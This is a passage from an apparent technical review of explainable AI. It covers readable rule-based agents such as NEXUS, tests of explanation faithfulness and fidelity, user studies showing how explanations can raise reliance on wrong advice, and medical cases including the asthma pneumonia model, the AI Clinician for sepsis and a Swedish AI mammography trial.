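| NEXUS, symbolic chooser | 2,229 | 9,417 | 84% | 52% |
| NEXUS, mixed chooser | 2,186 | 2,483 | 86% | 72% |
| NUDGE | 47 | 113 | 110% | 102% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 24,756 | 102% | 118% |

In ordinary Seaquest, the three choosers scored about the same, so using the readable one did not noticeably lower the score. In Kangaroo, the neural chooser had the highest average score, 1,889 against 1,030 for the symbolic chooser and 909 for the mixed one, but its scores varied so much between runs that the higher average is only weak evidence that it plays better. It also completed less of the level.

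With the enemies removed, the neural chooser scored zero in Seaquest, while the symbolic chooser scored four times as much as before. The mixed chooser improved only slightly, perhaps because its rules always allow fighting, even when there are no enemies. In Kangaroo, however, the mixed chooser held up better than the symbolic one. In Crafter, where the easier version removed the need to drink, all three choosers did at least as well as before.

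BlendRL beat NEXUS on most of these measures. Emunds and colleagues attribute the results of BlendRL and NUDGE in the easier games to detailed rules that take much more work to write. BlendRL's results also varied enormously between runs and depend on the set-up. It collected almost 16 divers per game in these experiments but never completed a rescue in the GRAIL experiments. The evidence therefore supports readable choosers over neural ones within NEXUS, but it doesn't show that NEXUS is the best way to combine rules and networks.

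The mixed chooser is also less readable than its short rules suggest. In Seaquest, it spent about 20% of all steps rescuing divers, which was 30% of the steps in which the rules allowed it. The rules therefore allowed rescuing in about two-thirds of all steps, and because they always allow fighting too, the network made the final choice in at least that many. When oxygen was low or all the divers were aboard, the chooser picked surfacing only 70% of the time, and the rules can't explain why it picked something else the other 30%.

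A car built like NEXUS could report to its passenger that it is passing because the truck is parked and the lane is clear. Engineers could also read the reward function used to train its passing skill. But if the car clipped the truck's mirror, an investigator would have to examine the network that steers to find out why.

NEXUS also received the exact positions of all objects instead of detecting them. When Emunds and colleagues added detection errors to Seaquest only during testing, every version performed much worse. The losses were small if training had included the same errors. In Kangaroo, the errors surprisingly improved the results. Cameras on a real road make less predictable mistakes than these. There was no user study either, so the number of checks is the only evidence that people would find the rules easy to follow.

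### Rules drafted by a language model

Language models can draft rules from a written description, such as a statute or a game manual. For NEXUS, GPT-4o used each game's manual or description to propose the skills and the rules for choosing between them. It also wrote the reward functions for Seaquest and Kangaroo, while people wrote those for Crafter.

The researchers kept most of the draft's structure but made many corrections. In Seaquest, they dropped one of the four proposed skills, changed the distance and oxygen limits, and reordered the priorities. In Crafter, they put fighting ahead of eating, drinking and sleeping, reversing the draft's order.

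A reviewer has to check the code that defines a rule's terms as well as the rule itself. In the Seaquest draft, GPT-4o's code calculated the number of divers aboard by subtracting the number detected in the water from six. With no divers in view, it would have counted all six as aboard and sent the submarine to the surface. The rule "if all the divers are aboard, surface" was sensible, and its trace would have looked correct, but the definition of "aboard" was wrong. The researchers replaced it with the game's own count.

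Anyone reviewing drafted rules for a car should therefore read the code that defines words such as "parked" and "clear" as carefully as the rules themselves, and test that code on scenes where the right answer is known.

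## Testing whether an explanation is true and useful

A car can correctly identify every parked truck and clear lane and still give a false reason for passing. To test the reason, engineers have to change something it cites and check whether the decision changes too. Even a true explanation may not help its reader, and only an experiment with people can show whether it does.

### Changing what the explanation names

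Suppose the car passes a truck and the explanation is that the oncoming lane was clear. Engineers can rerun the decision with a vehicle in that lane. If the car passes anyway, its decision did not depend on a clear lane. They should also change something the explanation doesn't mention, such as the colour of the truck. If the car then waits, the explanation left out something that affected the decision.

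In a rule-based car, engineers can edit a fact or delete a rule, and in a planner they can change a cost and recalculate the policy. With a network they usually have to change the camera image, which is easy to do badly. A grey box painted over the oncoming lane looks unlike anything in the training data, so if the decision changes, that may show only that the box confused the network. Adding a realistic simulated car to the lane is a better test.

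Researchers often turn this test into a number. Comprehensiveness is how far the network's score for an action falls when the software deletes what the explanation names, and a larger fall is better. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when the software keeps only what the explanation names, so a smaller fall is better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

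For example, suppose a network receives three facts: the lane is clear, the truck's hazard lights are on, and the truck has not moved for a minute.

| Facts the network receives | Score for passing |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 |
| All except "lane clear" | 0.5 |
| All except "hazard lights on" | 0.8 |
| Only "lane clear" | 0.2 |
| Only "hazard lights on" | 0.4 |

Deleting the clear lane lowers the model's output by 0.4. Deleting the hazard lights lowers it by only 0.1, because the truck's stillness also suggests that it is parked. The explanation that cites the lane is therefore better on comprehensiveness. But the explanation that cites the lights is better on sufficiency, because the output falls by 0.5 when only the lights are kept and by 0.7 when only the lane is kept.

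Both measures describe the network correctly, but they are useful for different questions. An oncoming driver who had to brake wants to know what would have stopped the car from pulling out, so deletion is the relevant test. An engineer who worries that hazard lights alone might trigger a pass needs the other measure.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that people have to justify the choice by the setting in which they use the explanation. They examine the notices US lenders must send to refused applicants, listing the "principal reasons" for the refusal. The law behind these notices and their purpose support some features of one bank's proposed method for choosing those reasons, but don't settle others. A company should at least choose its test before it sees the results, so that it can't just pick whichever one its explanations pass.

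Such disagreements are common. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares two faithfulness measures for explanations written by language models. On one set of questions, the measures gave conflicting results for 48% of the explanations, averaged over four models.

### Scrambling the model

Another test changes the model instead of the scene. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied it to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to a network. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the map each time. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned.

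They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared the maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels. Their example is a set of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation looks the same whether the network was trained on the random diagnoses or the real ones, it doesn't show how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

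Two simple methods, Gradients and GradCAM, passed these tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, and their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. This failure could mislead people because a neat outline of the truck would look like a sensible explanation for almost anything the car did. Some other methods gave mixed results. Their maps looked similar after scrambling, but pixels that had counted for the answer now often counted against it.

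Later work cast considerable doubt on the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes on tasks designed to remove this influence. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that maps of random noise score extremely well because noise never resembles the previous map.

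Binder and colleagues also blurred the regions each map marked as important and measured the effect on the network. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat several methods that pass the scrambling test. They explain that scrambling the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after scrambling. Engineers can reasonably be suspicious of a map that survives complete scrambling, but they shouldn't rank methods by how much their maps change.

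*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) extends both kinds of test to agents that play video games. The study compares five methods of making saliency maps on 1,000 states from each of four games. To check whether a map had found the pixels the agent relied on, the researchers hid the whole screen, uncovered pixels in the map's order of importance, and measured how quickly the agent's original output returned.

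Huber and colleagues had to decide which output to measure, because a Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. If rain lowered the value of passing the truck from −3 to −5 and the value of waiting from −3.7 to −5.7, a map of the Q-value for passing would highlight the rain, even though the car would prefer passing by 0.7 with or without it. A map meant to explain the choice has to be tested against the difference between the actions' Q-values. They found that a method's performance could vary considerably between the two measures.

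Engineers could adapt the scrambling test for a language model that puts traces into words. They would give it the log of a different decision and check whether its explanation changes to match.

### Fidelity where mistakes are dangerous

A surrogate also needs a fidelity test. A decision tree that agrees with the car's network in 9,500 of 10,000 states could still disagree with it in all 500 states where a mistake would be dangerous.

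| States | Number | Same action | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| All others | 9,500 | 9,250 | 97.4% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

The tree has 95% fidelity overall, but it predicts the choice between passing and waiting no better than chance in the dangerous states, which are the ones an investigator would mostly ask about.

A weighted score makes the problem visible:

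$$F_w = \frac{\sum_s w(s)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{same action in } s]}{\sum_s w(s)}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two models choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If each dangerous state has a weight of 100 and every other state a weight of 1, fidelity falls from 95% to 57.6%. Weights taken from the network's Q-values, like VIPER's, would be too low for any danger the network underestimates. People should therefore choose the dangerous states, using crash reports and near misses, and report fidelity for those states separately.

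High fidelity doesn't guarantee good performance. *ReShap* (2026) reports that on the lunar lander task, a tree agreed with one network in 78% of states but earned 46% of the network's reward. A logistic regression, which scores each action with a weighted sum, agreed in 73% of states but earned 198% of the reward. *ReShap* therefore treats reward as the main measure, which makes sense if the simpler model will replace the network. If the simpler model is only meant to explain the network, earning twice the reward suggests that it behaves differently.

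### Can people predict the system and catch its mistakes?

Emunds and colleagues counted the rules and checks in their symbolic choosers and argue from these counts that the choosers fit easily within human working memory, which holds about seven items. The claim is plausible, but it needs testing on people.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. The model was a simple formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some people could see the formula, while others saw only its predictions. Both formulas gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

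In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people with the visible two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's output. They did not follow its good advice any more closely than people with the hidden eight-fact formula did.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though the $350,000 figure was on their screen. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result.

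The other two experiments suggest that people were overloaded with information. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those who could see its formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. A remote supervisor busy reading the car's rules might similarly fail to look at the road.

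These experiments used online volunteers, a linear formula and one-off estimates, so they can't show how well people understand a policy over time. They are still strong evidence that someone can predict a model well without being good at catching its errors. Similarly, in the strategy-game study by Anderson and colleagues, explanations helped people describe an agent but didn't reliably help them predict its next move.

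*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) tested explanations of robot teams in which each robot follows its own policy. The paper's diagrams show which robots do each task and which tasks must come first. For a search-and-rescue team of nine robots with seven tasks, a diagram had eight boxes, while an older method adapted for comparison needed 534. Twenty people answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the diagrams and 3.1 with the older method.

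In a second study, 21 people used written explanations to answer questions about when robots do a task, why they don't, and what they do next. They did significantly better on all three kinds of question with the new explanations than with those from the older method. Nobody in either study worked without an explanation, so part of the difference could be due to the older method being confusing. The participants came from university mailing lists and were in their early twenties on average.

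People can correctly predict a system's action without understanding why it chose that action. In a study for *ReShap*, 50 people worked out which action a decision tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man would choose. The tree's tests referred to unnamed features, such as whether feature 13 was at most 0.81. Someone could answer every question correctly by comparing numbers, without knowing that the tree was playing a game. The study also had no comparison group.

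Few studies have had people compare representations directly. *HiBRIDGE* (2026) comes closer than most, with 20 people assessing explanations of a robot's behaviour from a hierarchical model and a flat one. Rachum and colleagues recommend comparing types of explanation through user studies with objective measures of success, and the same approach would work for rules, planners and networks.

### Why ratings are weak evidence

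Asking people whether they understood an explanation is much easier than testing whether they did. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) did both in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals, such as eating dots or losing a life as quickly as possible. One hundred people then tried to identify the agents' goals from four types of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

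| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Description of expected future rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they got barely more than half as many answers right with the description. When they were "very confident" about an answer based on the next action, they were right only 20.8% of the time. The saliency maps misled them, and the most common answer for every goal was wrong.

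Each participant in the study answered only four questions per explanation type, and some found the instructions confusing. Even so, the diagram study by Boggess and colleagues found a similar mismatch between ratings and results. People scored much better with the new diagrams but rated them significantly higher on only one of seven qualities. The researchers had told participants their scores before asking for ratings, so some people may have been rating their own success.

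Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that ratings of confidence or understanding measure opinions rather than practical effectiveness. The same objection applies to the preference studies by Khan and Nashed. Ratings can still show whether people would tolerate an explanation every day.

### How explanations increase reliance on wrong advice

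Trust is an especially poor target because an explanation can raise it when the system is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people made decisions on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as they were. Working with the AI improved their accuracy. Adding explanations did not improve it further, but made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

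Bansal and colleagues note that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the team. To see why this matters, suppose a supervisor has to choose between passing and waiting. Without explanations, the supervisor accepts 90% of the car's good advice and 50% of its bad advice. With explanations, the supervisor accepts 95% of the good advice and 75% of the bad.

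| Correct decisions out of 100 | Car right 80 times | Car right 95 times |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor without explanations | 82 | 88 |
| Supervisor with explanations | 81 | 91.5 |

In both columns, the explanations make the supervisor more likely to agree with the car. With the better car this looks like a success, although the supervisor would do even better by accepting everything. With the weaker car it makes the decisions slightly worse. Researchers who report only total accuracy could miss this, so they need to count accepted mistakes separately.

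### Would training and long-term use help?

Defenders of explanations can fairly reply that most of these experiments were short. The median participant in the study by Towers and colleagues finished in 14 minutes, while a remote supervisor might work with the same car for years and learn which parts of an explanation to check. The apartment experiments partly support this reply, because simple changes to the procedure helped people notice mistakes.

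An experiment can include training. In the study reported in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), people watch demonstrations of a robot's behaviour and then practise on new situations. One group predicts what the robot will do, and another also explains its reasoning. A manufacturer could give supervisors a similar course before testing them, provided every comparison group gets equally good training.

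But long experience might also make people less careful. If one pass in 500 is a mistake and a supervisor watches 20 passes a day, the supervisor sees a mistake about once every 25 working days. Between mistakes, the supervisor learns that agreeing with the car is safe. Experience may not fix over-reliance, so the manufacturer should repeat the test after several months of use, with known mistakes mixed into simulated scenes.

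### A minimum test plan

Suppose a manufacturer is choosing between written rules and a neural network with post-hoc explanations, and remote supervisors can veto a pass. The numbers in this plan are illustrative.

| Part | What to do |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | In 200 decisions, change each fact that the explanation cites, then one it doesn't cite. Also check that the explanation changes when the model or log is scrambled. |
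| Fidelity, if there is a surrogate | Report agreement separately for at least 300 dangerous scenes that people chose beforehand |
| Prediction | Ask supervisors what the car will do in new scenes |
| Error detection | Include known mistakes, and count both the mistakes supervisors veto and the good decisions they veto |
| Joint performance | Compare the supervisor and car together with each of them alone |
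| Comparison groups | One group sees explanations from the rules, one sees explanations from the network, and one sees none |
| Ratings | Collect them before telling people their scores, and don't use them to choose the winner |

If a surrogate makes no errors in 300 independently chosen dangerous scenes, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that its true error rate in such scenes is below about 1%. With 30 scenes, the limit would be about 10%.

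All three groups of supervisors should see the same scenes and actions, including the same mistakes. Otherwise a group might catch more errors just because its car made more obvious ones. The manufacturer needs a separate closed-loop test to compare how well the two cars drive.

The number of supervisors depends on the smallest improvement worth having. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

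$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of mistakes that the two groups catch. If explanations raise the share from 50% to 70%, 91 people per group are enough. An improvement to 60% requires 385. The formula assumes one scored answer per person. Several answers each would reduce the number of people needed, but the analysis must allow for the fact that a careless person may be careless every time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues handled their sample size well, using a small pilot to work out how many people they needed for 80% power.

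The manufacturer should also decide in advance what would count as failure. Suppose it wants explanations to help supervisors catch at least 10 percentage points more mistakes than they do without them. With 385 people per group, the margin of error is about 7 points. If the measured gain is 2 points, the true gain is probably between −5 and 9, so the explanations have failed. If the measured gain is 5 points, the range is −2 to 12, and the manufacturer needs more data.

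An unfaithful explanation of the network is a reason to try another explanation method, and to reject the network only if no method passes in the time supervisors have. The rules will probably pass the faithfulness test easily, but they could fail the error-detection test. If supervisors who see the rules miss the 10-point target, the manufacturer can't use supervisors' needs to justify choosing rules that drive worse than the network.

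## Choosing a representation in healthcare

In healthcare, the supervisor who can veto a machine's advice is usually a doctor or nurse. They remain responsible for the patient after accepting the advice, so they need reasons to accept or reject it.

Medical records make this harder because outcomes may take months to appear and are often confounded, meaning that something besides the treatment affects both who receives it and how they fare. Doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so a program that learns from records may associate strong drugs with death. Patients also differ in ways that nobody writes down. In an emergency, there may be only seconds to decide, which leaves no time to read an explanation.

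### The US and EU rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless the software meets four criteria that Congress set in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current, non-binding interpretation:

- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works with information that doctors ordinarily discuss, such as a single laboratory result or a published guideline.
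- It makes recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so need not rely mainly on the software.

The requirement for independent review is close to a legal test of explanations. FDA recommends that developers describe the inputs, the method, the data behind it and the validation results in plain language, and that the software point out missing or unexpected data for each patient. FDA includes machine learning among the methods it mentions, so a neural network could pass. One of its examples, a tool trained on 100,000 cases to suggest follow-up after a mammogram, fails because doctors can't see which facts the tool took from the record, whether the training patients resembled their own, or which variables influenced the advice.

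In FDA's view, software for urgent decisions can't meet the criterion on independent review, because the professional has too little time to review anything and is more likely to defer to the machine. Before the 2026 revision, this point came under the criterion on recommendations. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the overall approach stayed the same, and FDA still has not settled when a decision counts as time-critical. FDA's examples give some guidance. A tool that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk may be exempt from regulation, but one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours is not. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) lists an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device.

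Software that fails the test comes under device regulation, where FDA can demand evidence that it is safe and works. An opaque system can still reach patients this way.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent exemption for software that a doctor can review. It classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa, or in class III if an error could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess all software in class IIa or above. The AI Act's right to an explanation generally does not cover medical devices, but it does cover emergency triage of patients.

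### How asthma came to look protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a US project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. But another program, which learned readable rules from the data, produced the strange rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

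Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that pneumonia patients with asthma really did have a lower death rate than the general population, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. The data recorded deaths after treatment, but the hospitals needed to know the risk without it. Software that sent asthmatics home because of their low death rate would have denied them the intensive care that kept the rate low.

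More testing on hospital records would not have exposed the problem. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so predicting low risk for asthmatics would have improved a network's score. The researchers assumed that their networks had learned the pattern too. They could correct it for asthma, but they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive care. The researchers used logistic regression instead, because anyone could see and change its weight for asthma.

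Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of the patients with a more flexible readable model:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death and $\beta_0$ sets the baseline. As in the explainable boosting machine, each $f_j$ is one fact's contribution, which a doctor can view as a graph. The last sum covers 10 pairs of facts, selected from a possible 1,035.

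Suppose a patient's terms other than asthma add up to −2.2, which is a 10% chance of death, and the asthma term is −0.3. The total falls to −2.5 and the predicted risk to 7.6%. If the hospital admits everyone above 9%, this patient goes home. If a doctor questions the asthma term and changes it to +0.3, the risk becomes 13% and the patient is admitted. A neural network could give the same 7.6%, but it would have no asthma term for the doctor to question.

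Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy. Each score below is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above one who didn't.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

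The new model also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason as asthma. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds heart disease to the list. The rule-learning program had found none of these patterns, so a network repaired only for asthma would still have had the other faults.

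A doctor can repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero or making it positive, but the right value can't be learned from the records because hospitals rarely left asthmatic patients untreated. Someone therefore has to choose a value and take responsibility for it. Caruana warns that deleting asthma from the data would not solve the problem, presumably because related facts such as wheezing would carry part of the pattern. An insurer estimating its costs would want the original model, since asthmatics who get normal care do die less often.

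The asthma case doesn't quite prove that black boxes are unsafe in medicine, though it is often cited as proof. In a network with 46 named inputs, engineers could switch asthma on and off for each patient and see that it lowers the predicted risk. With the additive model, they don't have to think of testing asthma, but someone still has to notice the odd graph. That gets harder as models grow. The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues presented it by showing the six largest terms for each of three patients.

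### Learning to treat sepsis from records

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability, notes that the right balance between the two is still in dispute. This means nobody can simply write down the correct rules for treatment.

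Researchers at Imperial College London tried to learn a policy from past cases. Their system, the AI Clinician, appeared in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). It is a Markov decision process with these parts:

| Part | In the AI Clinician |
|---|---|
| States | 750 groups of similar patient readings, plus death and discharge |
| Actions | 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels |
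| Time step | Four hours, for up to 72 hours |
| Transition probabilities | Counts from intensive care records, leaving out transitions seen fewer than five times |
| Reward | +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days, −100 if not |
| Discount factor | 0.99 |

The developers built the model from 17,083 admissions in Boston and tested it on 79,073 from 128 other hospitals. They then used planning to find the best action for each state.

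Although this model is explicit, it explains only a limited amount. Its states have no names, and because it has only one kind of reward, the reason for every dose is that it gives the best expected survival. The paper calls the advice clinically interpretable based on a separate random forest, which suggested that the doses depended mainly on sensible measurements. That is reassuring about the policy as a whole, but it doesn't explain why a particular patient should get more vasopressor.

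The larger dispute concerns whether the policy is any good. The developers could not try it on patients, so they used off-policy evaluation, which estimates how one policy would perform from records of another. Each past patient gets a weight:

$$\rho = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

A patient's weight is high if the doctors happened to do what the AI Clinician would have done. For this calculation, the developers gave the AI Clinician's preferred action a probability of 99% and split the other 1% among the remaining actions. Suppose doctors choose the preferred action 30% of the time in some state. Choosing it multiplies the patient's weight by 3.3, while choosing another action that they use 10% of the time multiplies it by about 0.004. A single disagreement in 72 hours therefore makes the patient count about 1/800 as much as a match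 at that step would have.

The estimate then depends on the few patients whose doctors almost always agreed with the AI Clinician. In the test hospitals, doctors gave a vasopressor dose close to its advice 58% of the time and a fluid dose close to its advice 36% of the time. If these matches were independent, only about 31 of the 79,073 patients would match on both drugs for the first 20 hours. Matches cluster, so the real number is higher, but many of those patients probably matched because they needed little treatment and were likely to survive anyway.

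The AI Clinician's published score looks too good. It scored 84.5 and the doctors' policy 56.9, on a scale from −100 to 100. In the test hospitals 16.4% of patients died, which gives an average reward of 67.2 before discounting. This suggests that discounting removed about 15% from the doctors' score. If it removed the same share from the AI Clinician's score, almost none of its patients would have died, which no change in fluids and vasopressors could plausibly achieve.

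The developers also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the advice. Confounding could also explain this, since doctors may depart from typical doses when they see that a patient is doing badly.

A critique titled *Does the "artificial intelligence clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* challenged the system, and Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) responded with further details of their method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) made better use of the explicit model by having clinicians compare the futures that a learned sepsis model predicts with what happened to the patients. The model predicted that some patients would go home while still on vasopressors, which is clinically implausible. A network that only outputs doses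 would have given clinicians no such predictions to check. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, still describe the evaluation problem as severe.

Later experiments tested the AI Clinician's influence on doctors, not on patients' survival. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed both drugs for past cases. The AI Clinician's suggestions changed what they prescribed, but adding a simple explanation did not increase the effect. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians often accepted one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another.

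On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. CLOVERS, a US trial of 1,563 patients published in 2023, offers indirect evidence about this advice. It compared a similar strategy with more liberal use of fluids and found death rates of 14.0% and 14.9% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial did not test doses chosen for each patient, so it doesn't refute the AI Clinician, but it makes a very large benefit from the system's advice less plausible.

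### An opaque model that passed a trial

Breast screening is better suited to a test because radiologists make the same kind of decision thousands of times, and most of the cancers they miss come to light within about two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

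The AI was a neural network called Transpara. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, it gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious areas. In the trial, the software's assessment determined whether one or two radiologists read the images, and the radiologists could also see its marks.

| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
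|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial mainly tested whether cancers diagnosed between screenings would become more common, since many women now had only one radiologist looking at their images. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept anything below 1.20, so the AI method passed, but the trial did not show that it reduces these cancers.

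Based on the detection figures, the AI group had roughly 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women found at screening, but only 0.2 fewer found between screenings. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening, or might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up would help to settle this.

Nobody can tell from the network why it gave an examination a score of 10, but the radiologist can still check its answer by looking at the marked area and judging whether it resembles a cancer. This kind of check is much easier for a spot on an image than for a dose of vasopressor. It doesn't help when the network marks nothing, which is why the count of missed cancers matters so much.

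### Proof of benefit or an explanation?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that proof of accuracy and benefit matters more in medicine than explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and many treatments with a convincing rationale have turned out to be useless or harmful. His argument supports using the mammography software but not a readable model that hasn't been tested. Rudin, by contrast, argues for readable models in high-stakes decisions.

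Critics of London's position reply that a trial gives an average, while a doctor has to decide whether a particular patient is an exception. Suppose software finds 81% of cancers overall but only 40% of those in women with a rare implant, who account for one cancer in a hundred. Excluding those women would raise the overall figure only to 81.4%, so it barely reflects the failure. The AI group in the Swedish trial would have included only about four such cancers, too few to estimate a separate detection rate for these women.

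The reply is sound, but it assumes that explanations help doctors recognise exceptions. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this by asking 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with sudden breathing failure, sometimes with advice from a deliberately biased model. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without any model. The biased advice lowered it by 11.3 percentage points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

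Those explanations were heat maps on chest X-rays. One bias was to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, which a heat map is badly suited to reveal. An additive model would have listed age as a term, so the result is stronger evidence against heat maps than against readable models. But in the apartment-price experiments, people also missed errors in a formula they could see, so clinicians might still have missed the bias with a readable model.

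Other medical studies also provide little support for explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants saw only correct advice, so the study can't show whether explanations help people reject mistakes.

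A list of a model's inputs may help doctors handle exceptions more than an account of its computation would. A doctor who knows that the pneumonia model has no information about a recent transplant can discount its prediction for a transplant patient. The FDA's advice to disclose inputs, missing values and the make-up of the training data helps doctors recognize such exceptions, and developers can follow it with any representation.

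The asthma case also shows the need for both readable models and clinical trials. London's standard would have required a trial of the pneumonia network, and asthmatics might have been sent home during that trial before anyone discovered the problem. Reading a model can reveal faults that would make a trial unethical, but it can't show that patients do better.

### Which representation for which decision

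| Decision | What matters most | Reasonable first choice | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, such as whom to admit | Past care distorts the records, but the inputs have names | An additive model | Doctors who review every term and sign for each change |
| Dosing | A mistake can harm within hours | Written rules with dose limits | A reason and an owner for every limit |
| Imaging | Pixels have no names, but a radiologist can check a marked area | A neural network | A randomised trial that counts missed disease |
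| Treatment plans over months | There is time for review, and patients want different things | Rules from guidelines, or a planning model with named states | Rewards that the doctor and patient can see and change |

These are starting points. If a hospital has evidence that a neural network triages much better than an additive model, it should take that evidence seriously, provided it has looked for patterns like the one for asthma. A learned dosing policy could also make suggestions within the written limits, but only a trial could justify following those suggestions routinely.

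When a decision is urgent, a readable model offers little extra protection at the bedside. A nurse responding to a sepsis alarm has no time to examine the model's terms, so the hospital has to establish beforehand how often the alarm is wrong and for which patients. Readability still helps the staff who review the alarm afterwards.

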